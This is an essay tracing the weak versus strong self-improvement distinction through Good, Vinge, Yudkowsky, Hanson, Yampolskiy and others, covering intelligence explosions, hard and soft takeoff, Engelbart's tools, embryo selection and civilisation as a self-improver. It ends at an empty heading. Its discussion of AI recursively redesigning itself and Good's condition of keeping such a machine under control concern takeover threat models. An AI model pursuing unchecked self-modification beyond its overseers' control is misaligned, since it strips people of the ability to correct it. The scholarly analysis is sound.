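# Weak and Strong Self-Improvement: Ordinary Technological Progress and AI That Improves Itself

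## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Weak self-improvement and strong self-improvement are terms from writing about the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligences take over invention. Weak self-improvement means gains in skill, knowledge, tools or performance that leave the improver's ability to make further improvements largely unchanged. Strong self-improvement means repeated changes that increase that ability. Writers mostly use the terms to distinguish human technological progress, however fast, from what an AI might do if it could redesign itself.

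A scientist who buys a faster computer improves in the weak sense. Her simulations finish overnight instead of taking a week, so she tests more ideas in a year, and what she learns may help someone build the next computer. But she still chooses the ideas and interprets the results with the same brain. By contrast, a program that writes other programs might rewrite the part of itself that does the writing. If the rewrite works, the improved program makes the next attempt, which may improve it again or find nothing worth changing. Self-improvement is strong only if the gains continue over several rounds.

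Much of the early argument about such programs took place among transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present limits. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its mailing list, the Extropians list, introduced many people to transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Members also discussed self-improving software there as a practical matter. Sterlynne (1999), in a thread called *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, replied to another member, Hal Finney, who had described a program that could modify an abstract system and measure whether each modification helped. The program hit a limit after two or three rounds. Finney suggested that it had become more complicated as it became smarter, and Sterlynne thought the problem needed serious study before anyone tried self-improvement on a large scale.

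The argument that such a process might run away predates the list. The statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) kept that condition when quoting Good in *Technological Singularity*, but several later writers leave it out.

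Good's premises don't fully support his conclusion. They establish that the machine would be a better designer than its human makers, but not that the second machine would be a better designer than the first by any comparable margin. Without such gains, the series could slow to a crawl or stop. According to *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), the philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AI. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and much of the later dispute depends on the answer.

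Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, already distinguished fast technological progress from progress driven by superhuman intelligence. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" decades earlier, in a conversation about ever-accelerating technology, but thought von Neumann meant only normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

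Good had expected people to reach the first ultraintelligent machine by learning more about the human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed starting with a less capable program that would do some of the work of improving itself. He called this seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined it simply as self-improving artificial intelligence, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement (RSI) usually means a process in which each improvement raises the capacity to make the next. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, so a seed AI in his sense need not work alone. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, credits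 him with coining the term but defines it more strictly, as a program that rewrites its source code without human intervention.

### The history of the wording

Yudkowsky was distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement by early 2002. On 27 February, Yudkowsky (2002) replied to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in a message titled *Seed AI milestones* on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. Goertzel had described three kinds of self-modification. A human brain learns new high-level methods on top of fixed low-level learning rules, a second kind of brain could insert new neurotransmitters and change how its neurons conduct, and a third could rebuild itself at the molecular level. Yudkowsky classed the first kind as "weakly" self-improving and the other two as "strongly" self-improving.

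*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* defines both terms. Yudkowsky divides a self-improving process into an improver and a "content base", the material that the improver works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver is separate from the content and its intelligence stays roughly constant, while items in the content base contribute to one another's improvement. His examples are evolution acting on the genes of early humans and their ancestors, and modern human brains acting on cultural knowledge. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content directly increase the improver's intelligence.

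Let *C* stand for the content and *I* for the ability of the improver (the notation is not Yudkowsky's). In both kinds of process, the growth of *C* may depend on *I* and on *C* itself, since knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. The difference is that *I* is constant in weak self-improvement and rises with *C* in strong self-improvement. If *C* grows at the rate *I* × *C*, its growth is exponential even when *I* is constant. Progress can therefore accelerate without strong self-improvement, and a chart of exponential progress in science or computing cannot show which kind produced it.

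Yudkowsky drew the distinction to argue that the roughly exponential growth of human culture is a poor guide to how an AI would improve itself. Cultural growth came from an intelligence that was powerful from the start and stayed constant, whereas a seed AI would begin with a very weak intelligence that changed as it improved itself. Its progress might therefore fall below an exponential curve early on and rise above one later. He wrote that "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", which is a more cautious use of the idea than its later reputation would suggest.

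In July 2006 the researcher Eric Baum wrote that he saw no real distinction between the two kinds of process. Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply headed *strong and weakly self improving processes*, defended the definitions with some corrections. He would now call the growth of culture accelerating rather than exponential, and he would say that it should be possible to build some minds that are strongly self-improving, rather than assert that a seed AI is. Under the slogan "The further down you reach, the more power," he invited Baum to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz.

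That reply slightly changes the criterion, from whether the improver's own products make it more intelligent, as in the 2002 definition, to how deep into the machinery a change goes, as in the slogan. Deep changes may well be the most effective, but a single deep change that leads to no further ones would satisfy the slogan without meeting the definition.

The best-known statement of the idea is in Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky wrote that human beings "do not recursively self-improve in a strong sense", because nobody has yet rewritten the brain from which discoveries come. "In a strong sense" is an ordinary qualifier here, and the chapter does not mention a matching weak sense. His draft is dated 31 August 2006, a few weeks after the exchange with Baum. He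 used a related phrase, "Sustained Strong Recursion", as the title of one of his contributions to a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yampolskiy defined the labels most neatly in a 2015 classification of software. He distinguished modification, "improvement (weak self-improvement)" and "recursive improvement (strong self-improvement)", each a subset of the one before. In a companion paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), he wrote that recursive improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better". Both papers also list advantages that an AI programmer would have over a human one. Several of these, such as new senses for reading source code and the blending of deliberate with automatic thought, closely match a list in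 Yudkowsky's 2002 text. Some influence therefore seems likely, although Yampolskiy named no source for the labels.

Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy nevertheless divide self-improvement differently. Yudkowsky counts biological evolution and all of human culture as weak self-improvement, and reserves the strong kind for a machine that nobody had built. Yampolskiy separates programs that tune themselves from programs that repeatedly replace their own algorithms with better optimisers. Human science is Yudkowsky's central case of weak self-improvement, but it hardly fits Yampolskiy's scheme. Yampolskiy observed that computer scientists keep producing better AI with better tools. He doubted that this was self-improvement, since the scientists themselves "remain unenhanced", but in the next sentence classed it as an indirect form of recursive improvement.

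Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy also disagree about hardware. In his reply to Baum, Yudkowsky offered a faster and larger brain as a fair illustration of strong self-improvement. Yampolskiy excluded a system that only buys more memory because, he said, it becomes no better at improving itself. He required it to engineer a faster type of memory instead. His reason is not very strong, since more memory may also let a program search through more candidate rewrites, in which case the purchase did help it to improve. But the purchase doesn't give any sign that the program will find the next step easier to discover.

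Neither usage became standard among transhumanists or AI researchers. Alexey Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* and the Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry instead use the terms "recursive" and "non-recursive" self-improvement. The Alignment Forum entry describes human progress as non-recursive self-improvement.

### Three similar pairs of terms

People also use "weak" and "strong" to describe AI itself. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, and "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Many people have since used "strong" for general ability and "weak" for narrow ability. Both uses describe what a machine is or can do, and leave open whether it changes. A machine could have a mind in Searle's sense and never change its own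 code, or have no mind and still, in principle, become better and better at optimising itself.

Superintelligence has a weak and a strong form as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained them on the Extropians list in August 1998, in an entry for a list of frequently asked questions (Bostrom, 1998). Weak superintelligence is what one would get by running a human-like brain at a higher speed, perhaps by copying a person's mind onto a computer. Strong superintelligence would be better in quality as well as faster. Bostrom illustrated the difference with a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human one however much it was sped up. He added that the distinction may not be clear-cut. Vinge had made the same contrast five years earlier, also using the example of a dog, and called the two forms weak and strong "superhumanity". Both men classified minds by their ability, regardless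 of how they acquired it. A copied human mind running at high speed would therefore be superintelligent only in the weak sense, yet it might redesign itself and so improve in the strong sense.

Soft and hard takeoff describe pace. A hard takeoff is a fast, abrupt and local rise in AI capability, and a soft takeoff is more gradual. According to the Alignment Forum entry, recursive self-improvement could lead to either. Yudkowsky thinks a soft takeoff is improbable. He writes that a process turned on itself "should either flatline or blow up", since only a very particular law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two. This is a prediction about how strong self-improvement would go. If "strong" meant "explosive", the prediction would be true by definition, and he and Hanson would have nothing to argue about.

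### Four criteria inside the distinction

Whether a case counts as weak or strong depends on four things: what gets changed, whether the improver gets better at improving, how strongly and for how long the gains feed back, and who does the work. The writers above combine these criteria in different ways without distinguishing them, and the same case can be weak by one criterion and strong by another.

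In his reply to Baum, Yudkowsky was concerned with what gets changed. Applying this criterion requires deciding where the improver ends and its tools begin, which is less obvious than it seems in the example of the scientist. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he counted better interfaces between people and computers as a separate possible road to the singularity. If the improver is the scientist together with her computer, then buying a faster computer changes the improver.

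The 2002 definition and Yampolskiy's phrase about getting better at getting better both center on whether the improver gets better specifically at making improvements. A chess program that learns to win more games has improved, but it has not necessarily become better at revising chess programs.

The feedback can vary in strength and duration. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reframed Good's hypothesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a gain in ability produces when it is applied to the work of improving. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds the time each round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In Ord's analysis, growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A loop can therefore improve the improver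 on every round and still be too weak or too slow to produce anything like an explosion.

Yampolskiy distinguished direct RSI, in which the system makes every modification itself, from indirect RSI, in which it works with people or other systems. A laboratory where engineers and programs jointly build better programs could fit his description of indirect RSI, but it would not meet LessWrong's definition of seed AI while the engineers still contributed to the code.

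## Why human learning and science count as weak self-improvement

Yudkowsky classifies all of human learning and science as weak self-improvement because the human brain, which makes the discoveries, has hardly changed as they accumulated. People have still become far better at improving things over the past few centuries. A physics student today learns methods that Newton never had, and can find out in seconds what other people have already tried.

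### The argument from the unchanged brain

Yudkowsky makes this argument in his chapter on AI and global risk. People improve themselves by learning and practising, and some of their discoveries help them make more discoveries. But every discovery comes from a human brain, and our brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. Science has done almost nothing to redesign them. An AI with access to its own code, by contrast, could build whatever it discovered about thinking directly into the program that does its thinking.

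Yudkowsky denied in the draft that human beings recursively self-improve "in a strong sense". In the printed version, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he instead applied the phrase to natural selection and wrote that people improve themselves "to a limited extent". He expected an AI's self-improvement to "wrap around much more strongly" than natural selection or human self-improvement. The contrast is therefore one of degree, although readers often take it as all or nothing.

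Other technologies can't form such a loop. As Yudkowsky remarked in the draft, skyscrapers don't start doing their own engineering, no matter how tall they get.

Yudkowsky argues that the brain matters much more than the methods people have taught it, and his main evidence is the chimpanzee. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet chimpanzees do no science and would gain nothing from being told to test their ideas by experiment. He thinks people overlook the brain's contribution because they can see the methods and the facts but can't observe the brain's algorithms at work. The comparison shows that a fairly modest change in the brain once made an enormous difference, but not that the next change of the same size would do as much.

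Yudkowsky considered one challenge to the premise that human brains have stayed the same. The economic historian Gregory Clark had suggested that some populations evolved greater patience and more industrious habits between about 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky thought the idea crazy, but added that even if it were true, evolution would only have adjusted a few settings in the brain, without adding anything like the new machinery that separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's.

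### The protected level

In the blog posts of 2008 that became part of the debate volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky divided the work behind any invention into five levels. He admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary. An engineer who builds a bridge depends on all five:

| Level | What belongs to it | In the case of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | A practical problem and its solution | The bridge |
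| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity acts on a structure |
| Metaknowledge | Methods of finding things out | Mathematics and experiment |
| Cognitive level | The algorithms that do the thinking | The engineer's neural circuitry |
| Metacognitive level | Whatever designed those algorithms | Natural selection |

People change the first three levels all the time, but they have barely touched the cognitive level. An AI's metacognitive level is at first its programmers. Suppose someone then asks the AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This looks like an ordinary object-level problem, like writing a chess program. But if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself and so change how it thinks.

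Yudkowsky used the term "protected level" for a part that produces improvements but is not changed by them. He borrowed the term from programming, where an interpreter runs other programs without being altered by them.

Yudkowsky's first example was natural selection. Genes mutate, sex shuffles them, and the variants that leave more descendants spread. Each adaptation can open the way to others, so the gene pool builds on its own complexity and produces cats and butterflies, which are far more intricate than the process that made them, while that process stays the same. Yudkowsky counted the invention of cells, DNA and sexual recombination as exceptions because they changed how evolution worked. He noted that biologists divide the history of life around such events. Even with sex, however, evolution had no foresight and still depended on random mutation.

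Human culture follows the same pattern, but much faster. Farming freed some people to specialise in work other than growing food, and writing preserved what they learned. Science then taught people how to look for knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted that science and professional specialisation changed the exponents of progress, but he argued that they changed the brain itself only superficially. The first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, did not acquire a brain that followed it by doing so.

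These exceptions complicate the scheme somewhat. If sex and science each altered the process of improvement and began a faster era, then the level above was never completely protected. Yudkowsky wrote of "almost entirely protected" levels, but the scheme doesn't specify how much a process can alter the level above before it stops being weak.

One objection to distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement is that every system rests on something it cannot alter. A self-rewriting AI would still run on machine code at first, and always under the laws of physics. Yudkowsky replied that neither the machine code nor the laws of physics would be doing any of the optimising. The brain is different because it is fixed and also decides what to try next.

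### The exchange of September 1998

Yudkowsky had been making the argument for a decade by then. In September 1998 he and Robin Hanson discussed on the Extropians list how AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability. Hanson's side survives in the passages Yudkowsky quoted in his replies.

Hanson asked what could support an estimate of very fast growth, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. Humans, he wrote, had been improving themselves for a long time. By a six-year-old's definition of intelligence, which counts everything a person knows and can do, people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. He concluded from this history that people make the easy improvements first, so the greater difficulty of later ones offsets the advantage of being smarter. He also argued that the whole world economy improves together, and that most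 growth comes from many small improvements. Big, easy ones are rare, and he saw no reason to expect an isolated AI to find a long run of them.

In his reply of 8 September, Yudkowsky argued that the human record had the wrong structure to be a guide. Evolution optimised humans, which he described as "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI would be "C" being optimised by "C". He added that even if humans took control of their own genetics, so that A optimised B and B optimised A, the course of events would still differ vastly from the AI's.

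Hanson answered that cultures can choose to change what adults teach the young, so they are as self-enhancing as anyone could want. He also pointed out that the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, raised the rate at which humanity could grow without causing a sudden jump in population, such as a hundredfold increase within a few years.

On 10 September Yudkowsky replied by summarizing his position as a chain of causes. Evolution (E) enhanced smartness (S), and smartness enhanced culture and population, but "S didn't enhance E and S didn't enhance S". He also expressed the contrast as an equation. If *y* is the intelligence of a self-enhancing AI, its rate of growth is *y′* = *P*(*y*), where *P* stands for progress, so the rate depends on the intelligence already reached. For humans, the rate depended on something external, such as evolution or technology. He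 used the equation only to show that the historical analogies left out a term, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions against an AI's following it.

Part of this disagreement was over the meaning of "smartness". Smartness has obviously enhanced itself if the word means everything people know and can do, as in Hanson's example, but not if it means the inherited design of the brain. Hanson's point about easy improvements holds under either meaning, since a program that rewrites itself will also make the easy changes first. Yudkowsky expected such a program to go through breakthroughs and bottlenecks, with a long period in which it would need humans to keep it progressing.

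When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, a commenter, Tim Tyler, objected to the claim that smartness did not enhance evolution. Tyler argued that brains had been shaping later brains for millions of years, because people and animals use their intelligence to choose mates. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a cavewoman who falls in love with a man because a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will make later useful mutations possible, which is not how anyone chose mates. Tyler was right that brains influenced the evolution of brains, and Yudkowsky's 1998 slogan is too strong if it denies any influence. But mate choice only changes which traits selection favours. Evolution still depended on random mutations, and selection still acted on each one according to its immediate effects.

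### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Unlike most scientists and engineers, Douglas Engelbart was trying to speed up his own rate of improvement. In a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By augmenting he meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen's 2015 slides), and he explicitly ruled out isolated clever tricks. His team built a working hypertext system, which he showed to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968, along with video conferencing, email and the first mouse the public had seen.

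Forty years later Hanson used Engelbart's case to argue against Yudkowsky. In his opening posts in their joint volume, he imagined a company called UberTool whose tools would improve one another in a rapid burst. The company would keep the results to itself and become able to dominate most industries. Hanson thought that such bursts do occur but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart came closer to carrying out this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood what computer tools would look like long before others did, and his skilled team worked on them for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

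Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If Hanson was right, a single AI or a small team of AIs would face the same shortage of insights.

Yudkowsky gave his verdict on Engelbart in the title of a 26 November 2008 post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, a later LessWrong discussion thread, the mouse made people more productive but did little to make them better at producing further gains of that kind. In a comment, Yudkowsky explained that Engelbart had lacked "a strong, sustained recursion".

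The gains from better tools can run out even when each tool helps to build the next. Suppose that a programmer spends a tenth of the day handling text on a screen, and that the mouse halves that time. The programmer can now do about 5 per cent more work, including work on the next tool. But even if that next tool eliminated the remaining time spent handling text, it would add less than 6 per cent more, because the programmer spends the rest of the day thinking, which neither tool speeds up.

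A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* questioned whether the real gains were so small, asking whether an office worker with modern computer tools is really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" If the true figure is much higher, tools help more with invention than the mouse did in my hypothetical example of the programmer, and there is less reason to call Engelbart's project weak self-improvement.

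The two explanations are compatible, and one case can't decide between them, especially since the money ran out before anyone could see how far the loop would go. Hanson's explanation implies that an isolated AI would also need the thousands of small insights, while Yudkowsky's implies that it could escape Engelbart's limit by improving its thinking as well as its tools.

### What would take people across the line

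If human progress is weak because the brain stays fixed, changing the brain might make it strong. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described one route, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought any improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to pass it on, was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He also expected this route to be easier than building an AI from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems for humans.

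Vinge's proposals change the brain to different degrees. Mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, or office networks that make a group more effective than its members, don't alter anyone's brain. A direct link into the nervous system goes further. He suggested that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. His most radical idea was to have a grid of electrodes in place while an animal embryo's brain was forming, so that the brain would develop with access to simulated neural structures. That would change the cognitive level itself, but it would be a single improvement unless the resulting minds were better at designing the next interface.

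In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce expects people to edit their own genetic source code, starting with single genes and moving on to hundreds at a time. They would use narrow AI to find and correct faults, and the improved people would in turn improve the tools. By Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, this would be strong self-improvement if the edits made people more intelligent and those people then devised better edits.

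*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, estimates how much selection alone might raise intelligence. Parents using in vitro fertilisation would choose the embryo with the highest genetic prediction for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the standard deviation of these predictions among one couple's embryos is at most 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. The best of two gives 4.2 points and the best of a hundred 18.8, so extra embryos bring rapidly diminishing returns.

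Repeating the selection would avoid much of that limit. Laboratory workers would take stem cells from the chosen embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. They put the gain from five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten at under 65 IQ points, and from ten rounds at under 130. These upper estimates assume that researchers know which genetic variants matter. In 2014, nobody could turn human stem cells into working eggs and sperm. It is also unclear what a score so far above the existing range would mean, since IQ tests rank people against one another.

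Ten rounds of embryo selection could fit into about five years, but they would not count as strong self-improvement, because scientists with ordinary brains do the selecting, using much the same methods each time. Until the children grow up and can improve the technique themselves, the process is "A" being optimised by "B". The next group to benefit would also have to grow up, so each cycle of strong self-improvement would take two or three decades, however fast the laboratory works.

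Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when a reader asked whether people who modified the genes for their own brains would count as the same kind of recursion. He expected slow returns because nobody understood well how genes affect brains, even before allowing for the 18 years a child takes to grow up. He wrote that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have an almost inconceivable effect on society but would not be an intelligence explosion. Another reader suggested that a gain of 5 per cent per generation would still compound. It would, but ability would take about 14 generations to double, or more than 250 years at 18 years each. A program that gained 5 per cent a month would double its ability in a little over a year. Yudkowsky agreed that compounding genetic gains might have been humanity's future if not for computers, which he expected to overtake them long before "another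 ten cycles of the flesh".

Smarter researchers might shorten the research, but they would not shorten childhood unless they also changed human development. Childhood therefore sets a minimum generation time, so the loop cannot meet Ord's condition for growth towards infinity. Enhancing adults or running human minds as software would avoid the wait. Yudkowsky was also doubtful about enhancing adults. He argued in the draft of his chapter that the brain did not evolve to be modified by its owner, and that merely changing the balance of its chemical messengers can cause serious mental illness. Biological enhancement could therefore be strong self-improvement and still be much too slow to produce an explosion.

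### Does learning already change the brain?

Learning physically changes the brain. A reader named Pearson raised this objection to Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, pointing out that people grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, throughout their lives. People who are born blind and read braille also develop larger brain areas for their fingers. If knowledge consists of wiring, anyone who learns something has rewired the organ they learn with.

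Yudkowsky replied that he meant constant brains in the sense of constant "adaptation-algorithms", the rules by which experience changes the brain's connections. Learning braille changes many connections but, on his account, not the rules. He had made the same distinction in his 2002 reply to Goertzel.

Pearson questioned how anyone knew that the rules were constant. Adaptation might go deeper than researchers had yet found, and evolution shows that a process can keep optimising while its own methods of inheritance and reproduction vary. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence, because people do learn how to learn. Someone who can read, for example, learns almost everything else faster.

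The argument can still hold if the rules aren't perfectly constant, because people can't pass on the rewiring in their brains. A scientist can teach others a theorem or a technique, but she can't give them the trained circuits that produced it, and her children's brains start from the same inherited design as everyone else's. Another reader of the posts suggested using this to distinguish knowledge from cognition in humans, since people can copy knowledge from one another but not cognition. An AI might not have that limit, because it could copy a trained or rewritten part of itself directly into its successor.

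Hanson noted a trend in 1998 that is harder to reconcile with classing human progress as weak self-improvement. Even when people try to measure individual intelligence apart from its social supports, they find that it has been "increasing dramatically with time". The rise has been too quick for genetic change to explain most of it, and better schooling, nutrition and health are among the likelier causes. All of these depend partly on science and the wealth it brings. If so, the products of human intelligence have raised the intelligence of the people who make the next discoveries, which meets the 2002 definition of strong self-improvement. This can happen while the inherited design of the brain stays fixed, so the lack of change in that design does not rule out some strong feedback in human history. It is a reason to expect the feedback to be limited, because better food and schooling can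 only bring out what the existing design allows.

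## The view that civilisation already improves itself

On this view, strong self-improvement began long before AI, because the improver is a whole civilisation, including its schools, libraries, companies and computers. Civilisation has been improving these for centuries, and each generation has used the results to improve them further. Human progress counts as weak self-improvement only if the improver is taken to be the brain, which has not changed.

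Long-run growth figures give the idea some support. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. If economic output is a rough stand-in for the content *C* in the earlier model, where *C* grows at the rate *I* × *C*, then a constant *I* would give a constant doubling time. The actual doubling time has fallen more than ten-thousandfold, so whatever corresponds to *I* must have risen. Much of the rise may be due to population growth, since more people have more ideas, without making any individual a better inventor. But if the self being improved is civilisation, extra people improve it much as extra processors might improve an AI.

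### Thinking with culture and machines

Tim Tyler, the commenter who disputed Yudkowsky's slogan about smartness and evolution, argued for this view at length. In the 2008 discussion, he objected that people think with their culture and machines as well as their neurons. Tyler thought Yudkowsky had looked only at the neurons and so left out the culture and machines, which were what was changing.

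Tyler developed the argument in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, an essay on his website. He thought Good was wrong to tie the explosion to a machine that surpasses every human. In his view it required only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and he considered the "man-machine civilisation" to be one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. When Tyler began programming, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and fitting everything in took much of his time. Compilers and automatic memory management later took over that work, and other programs began to reorganise code, find errors and run tests.

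Tyler also called it a fallacy to conclude that the explosion can't have started just because individual humans aren't getting smarter. Networks of people and machines design today's machines, and both the machines and the networks are improving. He expected people to leave the process gradually, reviewing machine-written code less and less often. By the time they stopped, machines would already be writing most of the code, so he expected no sudden acceleration at that point.

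The philosopher Neil Levy also argues, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, that humans owe their success mostly to cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, and that we have less to fear from the singularity than many people think. This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees but doesn't refute it. Chimpanzees lack both the human brain and the culture that such a brain can absorb, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

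### Corporations as superhuman intelligences

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, applied the argument to companies. In a 2010 passage quoted by the philosopher Magnus Vinding (Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*), Naam wrote that greater-than-human intelligences are already all around us. They consist of people working together with the help of software and huge stores of knowledge, and they do research that no individual could do alone. Naam's example of one that improves itself was the chip maker Intel. Its engineers use computers to design faster chips, and the faster chips go into the computers that help design the next ones. (How much those computers really speed up the work is a separate dispute.)

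Yet Intel has not pulled far ahead of everyone else. Naam pointed out that its percentage growth had slowed as it got bigger, and that Google's had too, whether one counted revenue, employees or servers. He concluded that positive feedback is powerful but that negative feedback usually comes to offset it. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, a later debate with the journalist Dvorsky, Naam again described corporations as semi-autonomous superhuman intelligences that pursue their own growth and haven't "gone through a fast takeoff". In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl also counts democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences.

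Revenue is a poor measure of self-improvement, however, because a company's sales can level off once everyone who wants its product has bought one, even while its engineers get better at designing the next. A large group also isn't the same as a better mind. Intel can test far more designs than any one engineer, but it can't make ten thousand copies of its best engineer, and its staff may all miss an idea that a more capable mind would find. In Bostrom's terms, a corporation might be superintelligent in some respects but lack the higher quality of thought that he required for strong superintelligence.

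Naam's second argument would apply even to a better mind. The essayist Gwern quotes his calculation that, if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

The figure of 70 per cent is wrong because it assumes that the team could only build an AI as intelligent as itself, but in Naam's example it has just built one twice as intelligent. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the AI can do twice as much design work in the same time. Under Naam's square law, twice the work produces an AI √2 times as intelligent as the one the team produced, so the second AI scores about 2.8. The next two score about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. Naam was therefore right that the gains would fade under his assumption, but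 only after the machines had become much more intelligent than their makers.

### Better tools from the rest of the economy

Vinding went further than Naam and denied that a single company is the right unit of analysis. Intel and Google are small parts of the world economy and depend entirely on the rest of it. New tools come from what Vinding calls "an enormous conglomerate of tools", in which human ingenuity is one component that plays many roles. Programs already produce calculations and illustrations that no person could, and designers in nearly every field rely on them. Superhuman abilities therefore already help to build superhuman abilities, and the result so far has been continued growth.

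Vinding doubts an assumption he finds in the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, that human software engineers are the main thing holding machines back. Even if it were true, he argues, and a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on software, they would soon run short of chips and energy. They would then have to improve the whole economy, which people and machines are already doing. For Vinding, then, whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has jumped before, but recent trends in growth and in computer hardware make him doubt that an explosion will happen.

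The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall reached a similar view in *Self-improving AI* (2007), which asked whether any mind could improve itself without limit. An individual human seems to be a counterexample, since people learn a great deal but have limited memories, grow old, and show no runaway improvement. The scientific community does not have those limits. It outlives its members, and when one scientist is stuck in a wrong way of thinking, another can try a different one. Hall saw no upper bound on what the community could learn, and noted that science and technology had improved themselves along an exponential trend. The community is made up of the same human brains, so his answer depended on whether he treated the individual or the community as the self being improved.

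Hall concluded from this that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, not just one human-level machine. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than many writers imagined.

In 2008 Hall added an economic reason. A young AI that tried to improve its own hardware, software and infrastructure would compete with the world's specialists in each. It would do better to sell whatever work it was best at and buy the rest, leaving companies such as Intel to make its chips. Hall's earlier paper drew on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Using a faster rate for computing power, Hall predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. The AI could get that speedup by buying the new hardware, without designing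 any of it.

This is a good argument about the early stages, but it fails once the AI can design a chip more cheaply than Intel can. It also applies less well to the AI's own methods of thinking, which outside suppliers may not know how to improve. Trade could also speed up self-improvement, because an AI that earns more can buy more computers to run copies of itself. Hall's argument is therefore a reason to think a sudden lead by one isolated machine is less likely, but it doesn't rule out rapid improvement in an economy full of self-improving machines.

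### Disagreement over a sharp line

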